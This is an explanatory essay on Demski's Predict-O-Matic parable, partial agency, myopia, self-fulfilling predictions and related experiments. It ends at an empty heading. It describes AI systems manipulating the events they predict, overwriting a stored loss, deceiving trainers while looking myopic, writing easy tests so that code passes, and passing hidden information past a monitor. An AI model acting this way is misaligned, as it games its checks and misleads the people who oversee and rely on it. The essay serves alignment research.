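# Abram Demski's "Parable of Predict-O-Matic" and partial agency in predictive systems

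## The story and the idea of partial agency

"The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" is a short story about a machine that predicts the future and whose predictions change it. Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, posted it on the forum LessWrong on 15 October 2019. Earlier that year, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) had questioned models of rational action that place the agent outside the world it acts on. Predict-O-Matic is part of the world it predicts, although people tend to picture forecasters, like the agents in those models, as outside it. The machine's makers cannot agree on what follows from its effect on the future.

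The story belongs to *Partial Agency* (2019), a sequence of six posts in which Demski tries to take apart his own concept of agency. He asks why learning systems so often optimize through some channels of influence and ignore others. The story applies this question to Predict-O-Matic, an Oracle, meaning an AI system that only answers questions or makes predictions. It is trained to lower its prediction loss, a number that measures how far a prediction was from what happened. Demski had in mind something like gradient descent, which trains a model by repeatedly making small changes to its parameters in the direction that lowers the measured loss. The makers want the loss to fall only because predictions move closer to events, but it can also fall because events move closer to the predictions.

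The second requires the machine's answers to have already reached the world it learns from. In offline learning, the model learns from data fixed in advance, such as a decade of old share prices, which its outputs cannot alter. In online learning, which Predict-O-Matic uses, the model learns from events that its earlier outputs may have changed.

### What the characters argue

Nuño Sempere (2020), in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, describes a forecasting system that is ostensibly set up for accuracy but interferes with the world in ways nobody intended. If it predicts that stocks will rise, they rise, and many people vote based on its forecasts. Demski borrows Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever, but in his version there is no malice, and the boot is there because it is "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error".

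An intern opens the debate with an example about prices. If a forecast of rising prices brings in buyers and a forecast of falling prices brings in sellers, either forecast would come true. The intern argues that when several predictions would each make themselves true, accuracy cannot determine which one to give, so the machine will have to choose among them some other way.

A self-fulfilling prediction comes true, or becomes more likely to, because someone made it. (LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* also covers predictions that make themselves less likely to come true.) A fixed point is a prediction that is still correct after accounting for its own effect on the world. If announcing a 90% chance of a bank run raises the chance from 5% to 40%, the announcement is self-fulfilling in the loose sense that it makes a run more likely, but it is not a fixed point because 90% is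 still far too high.

A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe, but this is guaranteed only if the forecast does not affect the event. Under the logarithmic rule, for instance, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who believes rain is 70% likely and says so expects a loss of −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), about 0.61. Saying 90% instead raises the expected loss to about 0.76. The intern worries about the case where the machine's forecasts do affect events, so a proper scoring rule may not keep it honest.

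The engineer is unsure what to make of this. The engineer reasons that, inside the machine, the answer to a question is the same thing as the expected observation. The probability of the observation given the prediction is then the probability of an event given itself, which must be one. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that a machine still working out its prediction does not yet have a prediction to condition on. Demski answered that the machine might still be able to guess its prediction well, having learned how it usually behaves.

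A mathematician then contrasts Predict-O-Matic with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Predict-O-Matic is instead given the answer it should have produced, and each training step moves its outputs toward that answer. If it gave an event a 30% chance and the event happened, training raises that number. The procedure never checks whether a different forecast would have brought about an event that was easier to predict. The mathematician concludes that the machine need not settle on a self-fulfilling prediction, and that its predictions could instead go in circles or wander forever.

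The economist first compares the machine to a decision market, where people bet on what would follow from each available choice and the decision-maker acts on the prices. Later the economist prefers to compare it to an ordinary prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. This comparison is still worrying, because a trader who can cause an unlikely event can bet on it first. The economist's examples are assassination, flooding the streets with jelly beans, and ruining one's own company while betting against it.

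The engineer eventually argues that Predict-O-Matic might *maximize* prediction error, because of some kind of duality principle by which minimizing in one direction means maximizing in the other.

### What Demski stood behind

Two days after the story Demski published a commentary on it, and it is a good deal more cautious than the characters. He did not confidently stand behind any of their views about what would happen. Fiction had been easier to write, he explained, because characters can hold forth without caveats. The story reads as a quarrel over whether things will turn out terribly, but his own interest was in how such a system behaves. A system guaranteed to be myopic would suit some purposes and a system guaranteed not to be would suit others. (Myopia, in this literature, is choosing each output for its own immediate score, without regard to later scores.)

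Demski came closest to endorsing the mathematician's view. He thought that learning from the answer one should have given is critically different from learning from reward, and he considered calling the former "imitative learning". He heavily qualified the intern's claim about fixed points. One known method, logical induction, does search for fixed points and choose between them, but this takes a great deal of computation. Most algorithms don't search for fixed points and aren't guaranteed to reach one. Demski compared the situation to fashion, where publicity kept the business necktie standard for decades, while other trends end because they become popular.

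Demski called the market discussion loose and the engineer's duality principle a speculative conjecture that had occurred to him while writing. He suggested that, in the story, the engineer is trying to impress the boss. He also attempted a more careful version, in which parts of the machine gain by making events surprising relative to current expectations, but said he did not particularly trust the reasoning.

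John_Maxwell offered $100 for a crisp account of how a Predict-O-Matic with no special awareness of itself could go wrong. Demski replied that "goes wrong" covered too many different things. A machine might give worse answers now to get lower loss in the long run. It might stay myopic, considering one question at a time, but still choose self-fulfilling predictions strategically. Or it might drift into self-fulfilling predictions without any strategy. An argument against one of these possibilities may not rule out the others.

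The ending, part 9, has drawn the sharpest criticism. In it, a large cluster of connections inside the machine has come to think strategically. The cluster manipulates some outputs for purposes other than accuracy, but the learning algorithm keeps it because its useful information more than makes up for the errors. Fiddler, a reviewer on the forum, praised the story as a concrete example of how a seemingly benign AI can be dangerous but strongly disliked this part. Fiddler wrote that having the machine influence people at the expense of short-term accuracy contradicts the point of everything before it.

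Fiddler is right that the ending does not follow from the earlier arguments. On the mathematician's account, a cluster that gives up accuracy for other ends should lose influence to any cluster that supplies the same information without doing so. Demski in effect replies that the ending was not meant to follow. It was there partly to show that no character had got it right, because the subject is very complicated. Evan Hubinger, a fellow AI safety researcher, had pointed out to him that all the characters discuss where training leads in the limit and ignore inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. That bias could produce an inner optimizer, which is a trained model, or part of one, that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Demski agreed and described the ending as a nod to this, although the text itself hints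 at gradient hacking, where a model behaves so as to steer how training will change it. The ending is only a hint and does not explain how such a cluster would get established in the first place.

LessWrong's *2019 Review* put 116 posts to a vote and drew 88 voters. Voters with at least 1,000 points of site reputation ranked the story third. It also opens the volume on failure in a printed collection announced in LessWrong's *Book Launch* (2021). The computer scientist William Gasarch, an outside reader, complained in *Review of The Engines of Cognition* (2022) that the collection's AI essays went on at length when their authors should have tried their ideas out. He did not discuss the parable, but his complaint applies to it because the story contains arguments and no experiments.

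### Three examples of partial agency

*Partial Agency* (2019), the first post in Demski's sequence, sets out the idea behind the story. Partial agency is his provisional term for optimizing through some channels of influence while ignoring others. Full agency is the idealized opposite, optimizing through every available channel.

His first example comes from game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Abstractly, the equilibrium strategy a* satisfies

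a* = argmaxₐ f(a, a*)

where f is the payoff. The strategy enters f twice. The first slot is what the player does, and the second is what the other players know about the player and respond to. The player picks the best a for the first slot and takes the second as given, even though both slots describe the same strategy.

In the game of Chicken, a driver can gain by influencing how the other driver responds. Two drivers head for each other. A driver scores 1 for going straight while the other swerves, −1 for swerving while the other goes straight, 0 if both swerve, and −10 if they crash. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver goes straight 10% of the time and expects −0.1 per round. Suppose one driver is known to go straight 20% of the time. The other driver then does best by always swerving, and the bolder driver averages 0.2 per round. The equilibrium calculation misses this gain because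 it holds the other driver's response fixed. In machine learning, a stop-gradient does the same thing on purpose. It is a training rule that treats one path of influence on the loss as fixed, so the model learns nothing through that path.

Beliefs are the second example, and here the restriction is desirable. When a belief and the world disagree, we change the belief, even though a loss function measures only the mismatch and changing the world would reduce it just as well. If a forecast is 15 degrees and the thermometer reads 20, training moves the forecast toward 20 and does not change the weather.

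Rohin Shah, commenting on *Partial Agency*, thought this example did not belong with the others. He argued that nobody wants to minimize the gap between belief and reality for its own sake, and that we don't change the world to fit our beliefs because accurate beliefs serve other goals. Demski agreed that accuracy is a means to other goals, but he still wanted to understand the pursuit of accuracy itself. Designers of learning algorithms build in the aim of predicting the data, and he wanted to know whether that also creates an incentive to manipulate the data.

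Wei Dai raised a different problem, that training could produce an inner optimizer whose goal is a low number in the memory location that stores the loss. It would answer questions well until it became capable enough to overwrite the number. Hubinger doubted that training would find such a complicated goal. Wei Dai replied that simpler goals would score worse under long and varied training. Demski conceded that such a system could be myopic and still change the world to fit its answers, so myopia may be the weaker condition.

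The third example is an agent that respects its off switch. A machine running a factory produces less if someone turns it off, so it gives up some output by not disabling the switch. Demski had long been pessimistic about designing such restraint into an agent, which felt to him like fighting an immense pressure toward full agency. The belief example made him less sure, because there the restraint seems to result from the learning method. He hoped that some version of respecting human control would be as natural.

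### Why selection might leave gains untaken

All three examples raise the same puzzle, because evolution, markets and machine learning keep whatever scores well. If an agent ignores a channel that could raise its score, something that uses the channel should outcompete it. A selection process that rewards gains through only some channels would seem unable to detect what happens through the others, and so unable to prevent agents from using them.

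Demski's tentative answer is that selection rewards partial agency by default, so nobody has to start with a full optimizer and carefully balance its incentives to make it indifferent to one channel. To learn, a system must do roughly the same thing many times and get feedback each time. The feedback applies to whatever was active in that round, which gets little or no credit for benefits elsewhere. Demski applied the same reasoning to a predictor that could influence the questions it is asked later. Evolution is a cruder example. A gene spreads by outdoing its rivals, so it can spread by harming other organisms' reproduction as well as by improving its carrier's. A population can in principle evolve itself to extinction this way, with selection favoring every step.

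Shah offered the simpler explanation that learning algorithms usually treat each data point as an independent sample, so they cannot register that one answer influenced the next question. Demski first accepted this, then decided it was a red herring because he expected the same effect in Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that makes no such assumption. Shah had not meant independence to explain every case, so they disagreed less on this point than it first appeared. They still differed on powerful systems. Shah expected that a model able to reason, and trying to maximize something over the whole course of events, would notice the unused channels and start using them. Demski claimed only that one can reward partial agency while the rules of the game stay intact, and he allowed that a very intelligent agent might change the rules.

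Hubinger objected that a full agent can look myopic throughout training, for example because it is deceiving its trainers, and that full agents may be simpler and therefore easier for training to find. Demski accepted the point about simplicity but argued that if training penalizes manipulation, manipulators eventually lose, however common they are at the start. This argument is about training in the limit, and real training runs stop well short of that. Demski acknowledged elsewhere in the discussion that what algorithms do with realistic resources also matters.

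Demski called the concept "probably confused". The division into partial and full is crude. It seems odd to call an agent partial because it declines to tamper with its own reward signal, and a myopic agent may simply care about the present. Later in the sequence, in *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), he admitted that the idea had been tricky to convey. His open questions included how far ordinary training on right answers discourages a predictor from manipulating its data, and whether his argument that it does so could be made formal.

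## Whether training rewards a predictor for influencing later questions

Suppose Predict-O-Matic answers two questions in a row, and its first answer can change what happens before the second. A slightly less accurate first answer might steer events toward something very easy to predict, which would lower the total loss across both questions. In *Partial Agency*, Demski argues that ordinary training on right answers does not reward this trade and usually works against it.

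### The argument in numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest machine has a loss of 0.5 on the first question and 0.9 on the second, for a total of 1.4. A manipulative machine has a loss of 0.7 on the first question, but the second becomes so easy that its loss there is only 0.1, for a total of 0.8.

Let m be a parameter that controls how manipulative the first answer is, from 0 (honest) to 1 (fully manipulative), and suppose the losses change in proportion:

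first loss = 0.5 + 0.2m

second loss = 0.9 − 0.8m

The total loss is 1.4 − 0.6m, so setting m to 1 would minimize it. Gradient descent instead pushes m toward 0, because it does not differentiate that formula. On the first question, raising m raises the loss at a rate of 0.2, so training lowers m. The second question and its right answer then arrive as data, which training treats as fixed. Since m plays no part in answering the second question, its slope there is zero. Raising m does lower the second loss at a rate of 0.8, but it does so through the outside world, where gradient descent does not trace the effect. Credit for the easy second answer goes to whatever parameters produced it. Treating the data as fixed has the same effect on m as a stop-gradient, even though none was added.

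Research on performative prediction studies models whose use changes the data they are meant to predict. It similarly distinguishes a stable model, which retraining would leave unchanged, from an optimal model, which has the lowest loss once its own effects count. In the example, the honest machine is stable and the manipulative machine is optimal. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends both ideas to a world that also changes for reasons unrelated to the model.

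### Parasites

The example assumes that the parts of the network that manipulate the first answer don't affect the second. If the same parts affect both, the credit for the easy second answer does reach them, and the network could accidentally learn to manipulate.

Demski thinks this situation is fragile. Other parts of the network may be just as able to give the easy second answer, and they would share the credit without having lost the 0.2. He compares these parts to parasites. The manipulating parts may then gain too little to make up for their loss, while parts that answer the first question honestly keep getting stronger and can eventually take over.

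*The Credit Assignment Problem* describes an older kind of AI that had trouble with parasites. John Holland began work in the 1970s on systems made of small rules that paid one another for services. Some rules became parasites, getting rich by activating useful rules while contributing nothing themselves, and this proved hard to fix. In Demski's argument, parasites are helpful because they undermine manipulation.

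He makes the same argument about Solomonoff induction, which predicts by weighing every computer program that could be generating the data. Shorter programs start with more weight, and each observation multiplies a program's weight by the probability the program gave it. Suppose a manipulative program has 90% of the weight, enough to control the forecast, and a parasite has the other 10%. In each round, the manipulator loses 0.7 on the first question and 0.1 on the easy second question. The parasite answers the first question honestly and loses 0.5, then also loses 0.1 on the second. If these are logarithmic losses, each round multiplies the manipulator's weight relative to the parasite's by e^(−0.2), or about 0.82. After 11 rounds the parasite has more weight, and eventually the manipulator has too little to control the forecast.

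The manipulator loses because Solomonoff induction scores each program on its own predictions, regardless of how much the program influenced the actual forecast. A program gets no extra credit for making the second question easy.

### Credit for predictions and credit for actions

Reinforcement learning gives earlier actions credit for later rewards. If each loss is a negative reward, and the system weights the next reward at a fraction γ of the current one, then honesty has a total loss of 0.5 + 0.9γ and manipulation has a total loss of 0.7 + 0.1γ. Manipulation therefore has the lower loss whenever γ is above 0.25. At γ = 0 the system is myopic, and honesty has the lower loss.

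In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski attributes this difference to predictors getting their updates "for free". When a forecast is wrong, it is clear which output to change and in which direction. A system learning to act has neither piece of information. For example, a company that earned $100,000 last quarter doesn't automatically know which decisions earned it, or what it would have earned by deciding differently.

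To learn from its profits, the company needs a model of how decisions lead to results, or a strong assumption in place of one. One common assumption is that experience divides into separate episodes, such as games of chess, so that each reward belongs to the game in which it was earned. Another is that the environment keeps returning to the same situations, however badly the system does, so the system can always try again. Even methods called "model-free" often include a component that learns to predict future reward, and the rest of the system learns from those predictions.

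Demski conjectured that learning to act always needs a model of some kind, and that having a model always produces some form of myopia. He called this part of the essay "crazier" than the rest. Policy gradient methods, which credit each reward to all the actions before it, may be a counterexample. Much of this credit is undeserved, but the mistakes tend to cancel out over many trials, so the average update is in the right direction. Demski came to see this as a plausible exception, though he suspected that the mistakes cancel only if similar situations keep coming up.

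This exception would apply to Predict-O-Matic if its makers trained it with a policy gradient on total loss over time. The −0.8 would then reach m. Predict-O-Matic would still be scored on prediction loss, but it would no longer have the protection that Demski describes.

### A definition of myopia

Later in the sequence, Demski tried to define myopia formally. Let f_n(i) be the weight of reward i in decision n. In the strictest case, which he calls absolute myopia, f_n(i) is 1 when i = n and 0 otherwise. In the two-question example, the two rewards have weights of 1 and 0 in the first decision and 0 and 1 in the second.

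An objective is myopic if f_n(i), the weight that decision n gives to reward i, cannot be written as a function of i alone. In other words, the weight of a particular reward depends on which decision is being made. A system that maximizes total reward is not myopic, because every decision gives every reward a weight of 1. A system in which each reward counts half as much as the one before is not myopic either, because all its decisions can share the weights 1, ½, ¼ and so on. The definition is therefore more about consistency between decisions than about short-sightedness.

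The definition also leaves out some of what Demski wanted to capture. An absolutely myopic machine can still choose a self-fulfilling prediction strategically, because that improves its score on the current question. Nor does the definition cover the stop-gradient in the Nash equilibrium example, where a player ignores the effect of being predictable. Demski considered a broader definition, on which a myopic system passes up changes that would help some of its decisions and hurt none, but he found it unsatisfying because it describes only what the system fails to do.

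### Objections

This argument doesn't answer Wei Dai's worry about a system that overwrites its recorded loss, because overwriting is rewarded on the current question. Another commenter on *Partial Agency* described how the problem could arise even in a system whose initial goal is to give accurate answers. As the system learns more about itself, it finds the memory location that stores the right answer. It learns that the stored answer always matches the accurate one, and its goal shifts from giving the accurate answer to matching the stored one. This could happen after training ends, when there is no longer any loss to correct it.

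Hubinger wanted a stricter kind of myopia, in which the system's goal concerns only its output, not the output's effects. Demski replied that any goal about the world can be turned into a goal about outputs by scoring each output by its expected results. Hubinger said he meant a goal that one can calculate without working out the output's consequences. Such a goal would rule out tampering, but he did not explain how to train a system to have it.

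Shah's explanation that learning algorithms treat data points as independent led Demski to distinguish that assumption, which means ignoring the past, from myopia, which means not looking ahead. He had previously conflated the two. A weather forecaster who uses yesterday's pressure to predict today's rain does not treat the days as independent, but can still be scored one day at a time. Similarly, giving Predict-O-Matic a memory would not by itself give it an incentive to plan.

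Hubinger's point that full agents may be simpler, and so easier for training to find, is harder to set aside. Demski admitted that the parasite argument does not rule out inner optimizers. Parasites need to know how to exploit the easy question. If one coherent structure both plans the manipulation and knows how to profit from it, few other parts can take advantage, and that structure gets all the credit. An inner optimizer that only looked myopic during training would never take the 0.2 loss there, so training would have nothing to penalize.

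This gap is serious because a network would probably need some structure that plans in order to manipulate events on purpose, and Demski's argument is weakest for networks with such a structure. The argument is stronger for simple learners, whose manipulation would have to build up from small, uncoordinated changes.

### When selection brings the incentive back

Ofer, another commenter, thought the argument would not apply to evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of models, copy the ones that score well and discard the others. In Ofer's example, the answer to the first question is random, so no model can do better than chance on it. Raising a certain parameter makes the second question easier. Gradient descent would not push this parameter up, but Ofer expected evolution to favor models in which it was high. Demski asked why those models would do better than the rest. If the whole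 population faces the same second question, every model benefits from the manipulation, including the ones that did nothing to bring it about. Ofer agreed and marked the argument about evolution as incorrect.

Demski's answer depends on the models sharing a world. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested learners that each had their own world. They built two very simple tests in which a learner could improve its future score by changing its future data, and a learner failed if it did so.

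The first is a prediction test in which the learner predicts two random numbers. Both have an average of zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable on the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but lowers the error later.

In the other test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always raises the current round's reward by half a point and lowers the next round's by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor γ to zero, so the agent was supposed to maximize only the current round's reward and therefore defect.

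Ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the top 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Learners in large populations often failed, even though the loss and the rewards had not changed. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent copying.

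Population-based training can pick up the incentive because each learner stays in the environment that its earlier behavior affected. A learner that made its environment easier to predict outscores its rivals, and the procedure copies it. Krueger and colleagues tested a fix called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that the next learner to arrive benefits from the previous one's behavior. This makes the other learners parasites in Demski's sense. Context swapping brought failures close to the level of ordinary training in both tests, with some exceptions. For example, with 10 learners and copying at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

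A single agent could also fail to behave myopically when trained with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action from experience. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it mostly saw cooperation following cooperation, which earned a reward of 0, and defection following defection, which earned −0.5. This made cooperating look about as good as defecting. In 10 of 30 runs the agent settled on cooperating most of the time, even though γ was zero. This result required deliberately set starting conditions, without which the agent always learned to defect. The experiment shows that setting γ to zero doesn't guarantee myopic behavior, but it doesn't suggest that such failures are common.

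The researchers also simulated a news recommender with 10 types of users and 10 types of articles. Showing users an article made them more interested in that type, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed the users faster and shifted their interests further. The extra change appeared only in learners that were more than 60% accurate, and context swapping didn't prevent it.

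These experiments all used toy environments, and the researchers set up the recommender so that it could change its users. The prediction test has no inputs and only two numbers to learn, so it is weak evidence of what a large network would do. Still, the results fit Demski's argument where it should apply, and they show how easily someone could undo the protection by accident. For example, a company would be running a crude form of population-based training if it trained several versions of a forecaster, gave each its own customers, and kept the one with the best record.

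### Language models and planning ahead

Language models are the most familiar predictors, and they learn mostly offline, from text that already exists. A prediction made during offline training cannot change the next word in the text. But this training is not entirely myopic, because the model's internal calculations at one word remain available when it predicts later words, and training adjusts them to improve those later predictions too.

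Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much this matters by blocking that form of credit. They trained a version of GPT-2, a small language model, in which the loss at one position could not change the calculations at earlier positions. This myopic model had a loss of 3.40, compared with 3.28 for a normally trained model and 5.33 for one with no access to earlier words. The myopic model therefore made good use of earlier calculations, even though training had not shaped them for later use. The benefit of preparing ahead grew with size in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. In an artificial task designed to require preparation, the normal model succeeded and the myopic one did little better than always guessing zero.

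janus (2023), in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, argues that preparing to predict later text is very different from making later text easier to predict. Training rewards the first and not the second. Caspar Oesterheld illustrated the difference in the comments with a model that predicts two consecutive Fibonacci numbers. The part that predicts the first number could hide a hint for the next part in the decimal places, writing 55.0000000000034 instead of 55 to pass along the previous number, 34. During training, however, the next part receives the true first number from the data, so the hint never arrives and only makes the first prediction less accurate.

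This protection weakens when models train on text that models wrote or influenced. janus considers it unclear, in theory and in practice, what happens then. Such a model is closer to Predict-O-Matic, because its earlier outputs can affect its later training data. Demski's argument would still apply to ordinary gradient descent, but the data alone would no longer rule out manipulation.

### Making agents myopic on purpose

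Reinforcement learning doesn't have this protection by default, so Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried adding it. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains agents to choose each action only for its immediate reward. To keep the agents useful, that reward can include an overseer's judgment of how much the action will help later. Shah, the paper's senior author, had told Demski in 2019 that he expected this kind of restriction to handicap powerful systems too much or not to work at all.

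One of their experiments closely resembles the two-question problem. A language model first writes tests for a programming task, then writes code that has to pass them. It earns a reward for valid and correct tests, and another when the code passes. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which its code could easily pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model had a lower measured reward but did better on the held-back tests. Both models received the same rewards for each step, and their training differed only in whether the reward for the code could affect how the model learned to write tests.

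The other two experiments had similar results. In one, a model learned to pass information to its own later step without a monitor catching it, and MONA prevented this. In the other, an agent in a simple grid world could collect a reward twice by blocking a camera. The fully myopic agent didn't learn to do this, and agents trained to look further ahead were more likely to learn it.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers. It can also reduce performance, because the agent won't learn good long-term strategies if the overseer doesn't recognize their value. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. Because their agents learned from rewards, the experiments don't test Demski's claim that training on right answers discourages manipulation without any special design.

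The researchers also found that the method failed when they replaced the overseer's judgment of the first step with a score based on how a frozen model completed the task. The agent was still myopic, but it learned to influence the frozen model, and the cheating returned. Its immediate reward now depended on the later outcome, so it could still learn to manipulate later steps while looking only one step ahead.

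## Whether training produces self-fulfilling predictions

Even a myopic predictor can make self-fulfilling predictions, because they can improve its score on the question it is answering. It could arrive at one in three ways. Each round of training could move its forecasts toward events that its earlier forecasts helped cause. It could search for a fixed point by working out how people would react to each possible forecast. Or it could choose the forecast with the best expected score, taking into account the forecast's own effect on the event. These three processes can lead to different answers even in a very simple case.

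### A worked example

Suppose that announcing a probability p gives the event a true probability of

q = 0.3 + 0.5p

The fixed point is 0.6, because announcing 60% makes the event 60% likely. Under squared error, the machine loses (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. Its expected loss is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is 0.24 at the fixed point. Substituting the formula for q reduces the expected loss to

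0.3 − 0.1p

The loss is lowest at p = 1, where it is 0.20 and the true probability is 0.8. The best-scoring machine therefore predicts the event with certainty, even though the event fails to happen one time in five.

Exaggerating lowers the expected loss, which is the sum of q(1 − q), for the uncertainty of the event, and (p − q)², for the error in the announcement. At the fixed point these terms are 0.24 and 0. At p = 1 they are 0.16 and 0.04, so exaggerating adds 0.04 of error but removes 0.08 of uncertainty.

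Gradient descent doesn't find this answer, because it treats each outcome as fixed and moves p toward it. The average slope is 2(p − q), or p − 0.6, so p moves toward 0.6 from either side. If the makers instead retrained the machine fully after each announcement, its announcements would go from 1 to 0.8, then 0.7, then 0.65, approaching 0.6. Treutlein and Hudson (2023), in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, showed that updates of this kind can settle only at fixed points. They added that policy gradients would instead reach the best-scoring announcement, because they also account for the announcement's effect on the event.

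### Several fixed points, or none

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example with three fixed points. A newspaper's AI announces the probability p of a run on a bank, and readers react so that the true probability is

q = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Announcing a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run would be correct. A machine that drifts ends up at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above, while a machine that searches could return any of the three. Announcing 10% and announcing 90% have the same expected squared error, 0.09. But a machine free to choose any announcement would do better by announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run about 95% likely and lowers the expected loss to 0.054.

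If the true probability changes smoothly with the announcement, at least one fixed point always exists, but a threshold can leave none. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. Any forecast up to 70% is therefore too low, and any forecast above 70% is too high. Gradient descent keeps crossing the threshold without settling, much as the mathematician in Demski's story expected.

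The best-scoring forecast here is exactly 70%. With that forecast, the patients don't get the extra care, their risk stays at 90%, and the expected squared error is 0.13. Any forecast that triggers the care has an expected squared error above 0.41. So a machine that picks the forecast with the best expected score can do serious harm without making a self-fulfilling prediction.

### What proper scoring rules reward

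Oesterheld and colleagues proved that changing the scoring rule does not solve the problem in general. For any strictly proper rule, there are cases where the only fixed point is not the best-scoring forecast. They also found that when reactions are drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0 or 1.

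There is also a limit on how dishonest the predictor can be. With squared error and two outcomes, the gap between the announced and true probabilities is at most half the slope of the reaction. In the worked example, the slope is 0.5, so the limit is 0.25, and the actual gap is 0.2. A predictor with little influence therefore has little to gain from exaggerating.

For yes-or-no questions, they showed that a specially designed scoring rule can make the gap as small as one likes. But under such a rule, the penalty for a given error varies enormously with the true probability, so an AI trained on it might forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no rule can remove the gap.

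In simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated reactions, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 from the truth and 0.15 from the fixed point. Distance here is the square root of the summed squared differences across the five probabilities. The reactions were linear and not based on real events, so the figures are only a rough guide. The results also assume a predictor that knows how people will react and optimizes its forecasts accordingly. They don't show whether ordinary training would produce such a predictor.

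### Whether the predictor has to recognize itself

John_Maxwell argued that training would not produce self-fulfilling predictions by default. He called existing learning algorithms "dualists" because they treat data about themselves like any other data. Predict-O-Matic might learn that the world contains an accurate forecasting machine without treating that machine as itself. He compared making self-fulfilling predictions to the reasoning of a stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued, realizes that saying so would bring the price down, and looks for a column that would still be true after publication. That search is an extra step, and John_Maxwell saw no reason for a predictor to take it unless someone had built it in.

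Hubinger replied that training favors simple models. If the data forces a model to represent its own behavior, a dualist model has to store its prediction method twice, once for making predictions and once as a fact about the world. A model that uses the same machinery for both is simpler. John_Maxwell answered that training data is rarely about the model, and that a file-compression program isn't especially good at compressing its own code. That comparison doesn't address Hubinger's point, which was about the size of the model. Even if Hubinger is right that the model would recognize itself, it would not necessarily search for fixed points.

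Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, traced his disagreement with John_Maxwell to the difference between offline and online learning. Nothing in offline learning favors a model that accounts for its influence, but an online procedure that tries random changes and keeps what works should favor models that find fixed points. John_Maxwell said this sounded like reinforcement learning, which he had not meant to discuss. Finnveden thought developers could drift into it by scoring live forecasts while believing they were still doing ordinary supervised learning.

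Finnveden was right that the training method matters, but his procedure would usually go past the fixed point. In the worked example, the fixed point is 0.6, but keeping whatever lowers the average loss leads to an announcement of 1.

John_Maxwell gave his prize to a commenter called Bunthut, who showed how a dualist machine could still go wrong. Suppose the machine believes that "the metal box on your desk" always makes whichever self-fulfilling prediction leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks it how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. A low answer would make the owner neglect the records and buy paper, so the machine expects the box to give the lowest self-fulfilling probability. That makes this probability the correct answer, so the machine gives it. Because the machine is the box, its belief about the box comes true. Bunthut did not explain how a machine would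 come to believe something so odd.

### Drifting without self-awareness

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who works on the mathematics of learning agents, replied to John_Maxwell with a model in which the predictor does not model its own effect on outcomes. In each round, the predictor announces one of two outcomes, A or B, choosing at random with the probabilities it currently assigns to them. If it announces A, A happens 99% of the time, and if it announces B, B always happens. The predictor is a Bayesian learner that assumes A has a fixed probability and estimates it.

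Kosoy claims that the machine will converge on always predicting B. If it predicts B half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time, so its estimate for B rises. It then predicts B more often, which makes B happen more often still, until it always predicts B. This happens because predicting A sometimes fails to make A happen, even though the machine never compares the two predictions.

The proof is about what happens in the limit, and the pull toward B is very weak. A Bayesian learner of this kind gives all past rounds equal weight, so its beliefs change more and more slowly. With a uniform prior, it needs, on average, about 2¹⁰⁰ times as many rounds as it has already seen to halve the probability it gives to A. A learner that instead moves its estimate 1% of the way toward each new outcome needs only about 7,000 rounds. If "A" also came true every time, there would be no pull in either direction,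 and chance in the early rounds would largely decide the result.

In a more everyday example from Demski, a user often asks the machine to predict what they will do, and tends to do what it predicts. The predictions make the user's behavior more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and the behavior becomes more regular still. They reach a fixed point without either one searching for it. If the machine learned to anticipate this process, it could predict the fixed point directly, so there is no sharp distinction between drifting into a fixed point and searching for one.

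There is some evidence that people react this way. In one experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people chose between taking one box and taking two in each of five rounds, and after each round they saw what an AI had predicted. When the AI always predicted two boxes, people's choices shifted toward two, so its accuracy rose although the AI had not improved. When it always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed about the same. The effect therefore depends on what the AI predicts, and five rounds are too few to show where the shift would end.

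### Possible remedies

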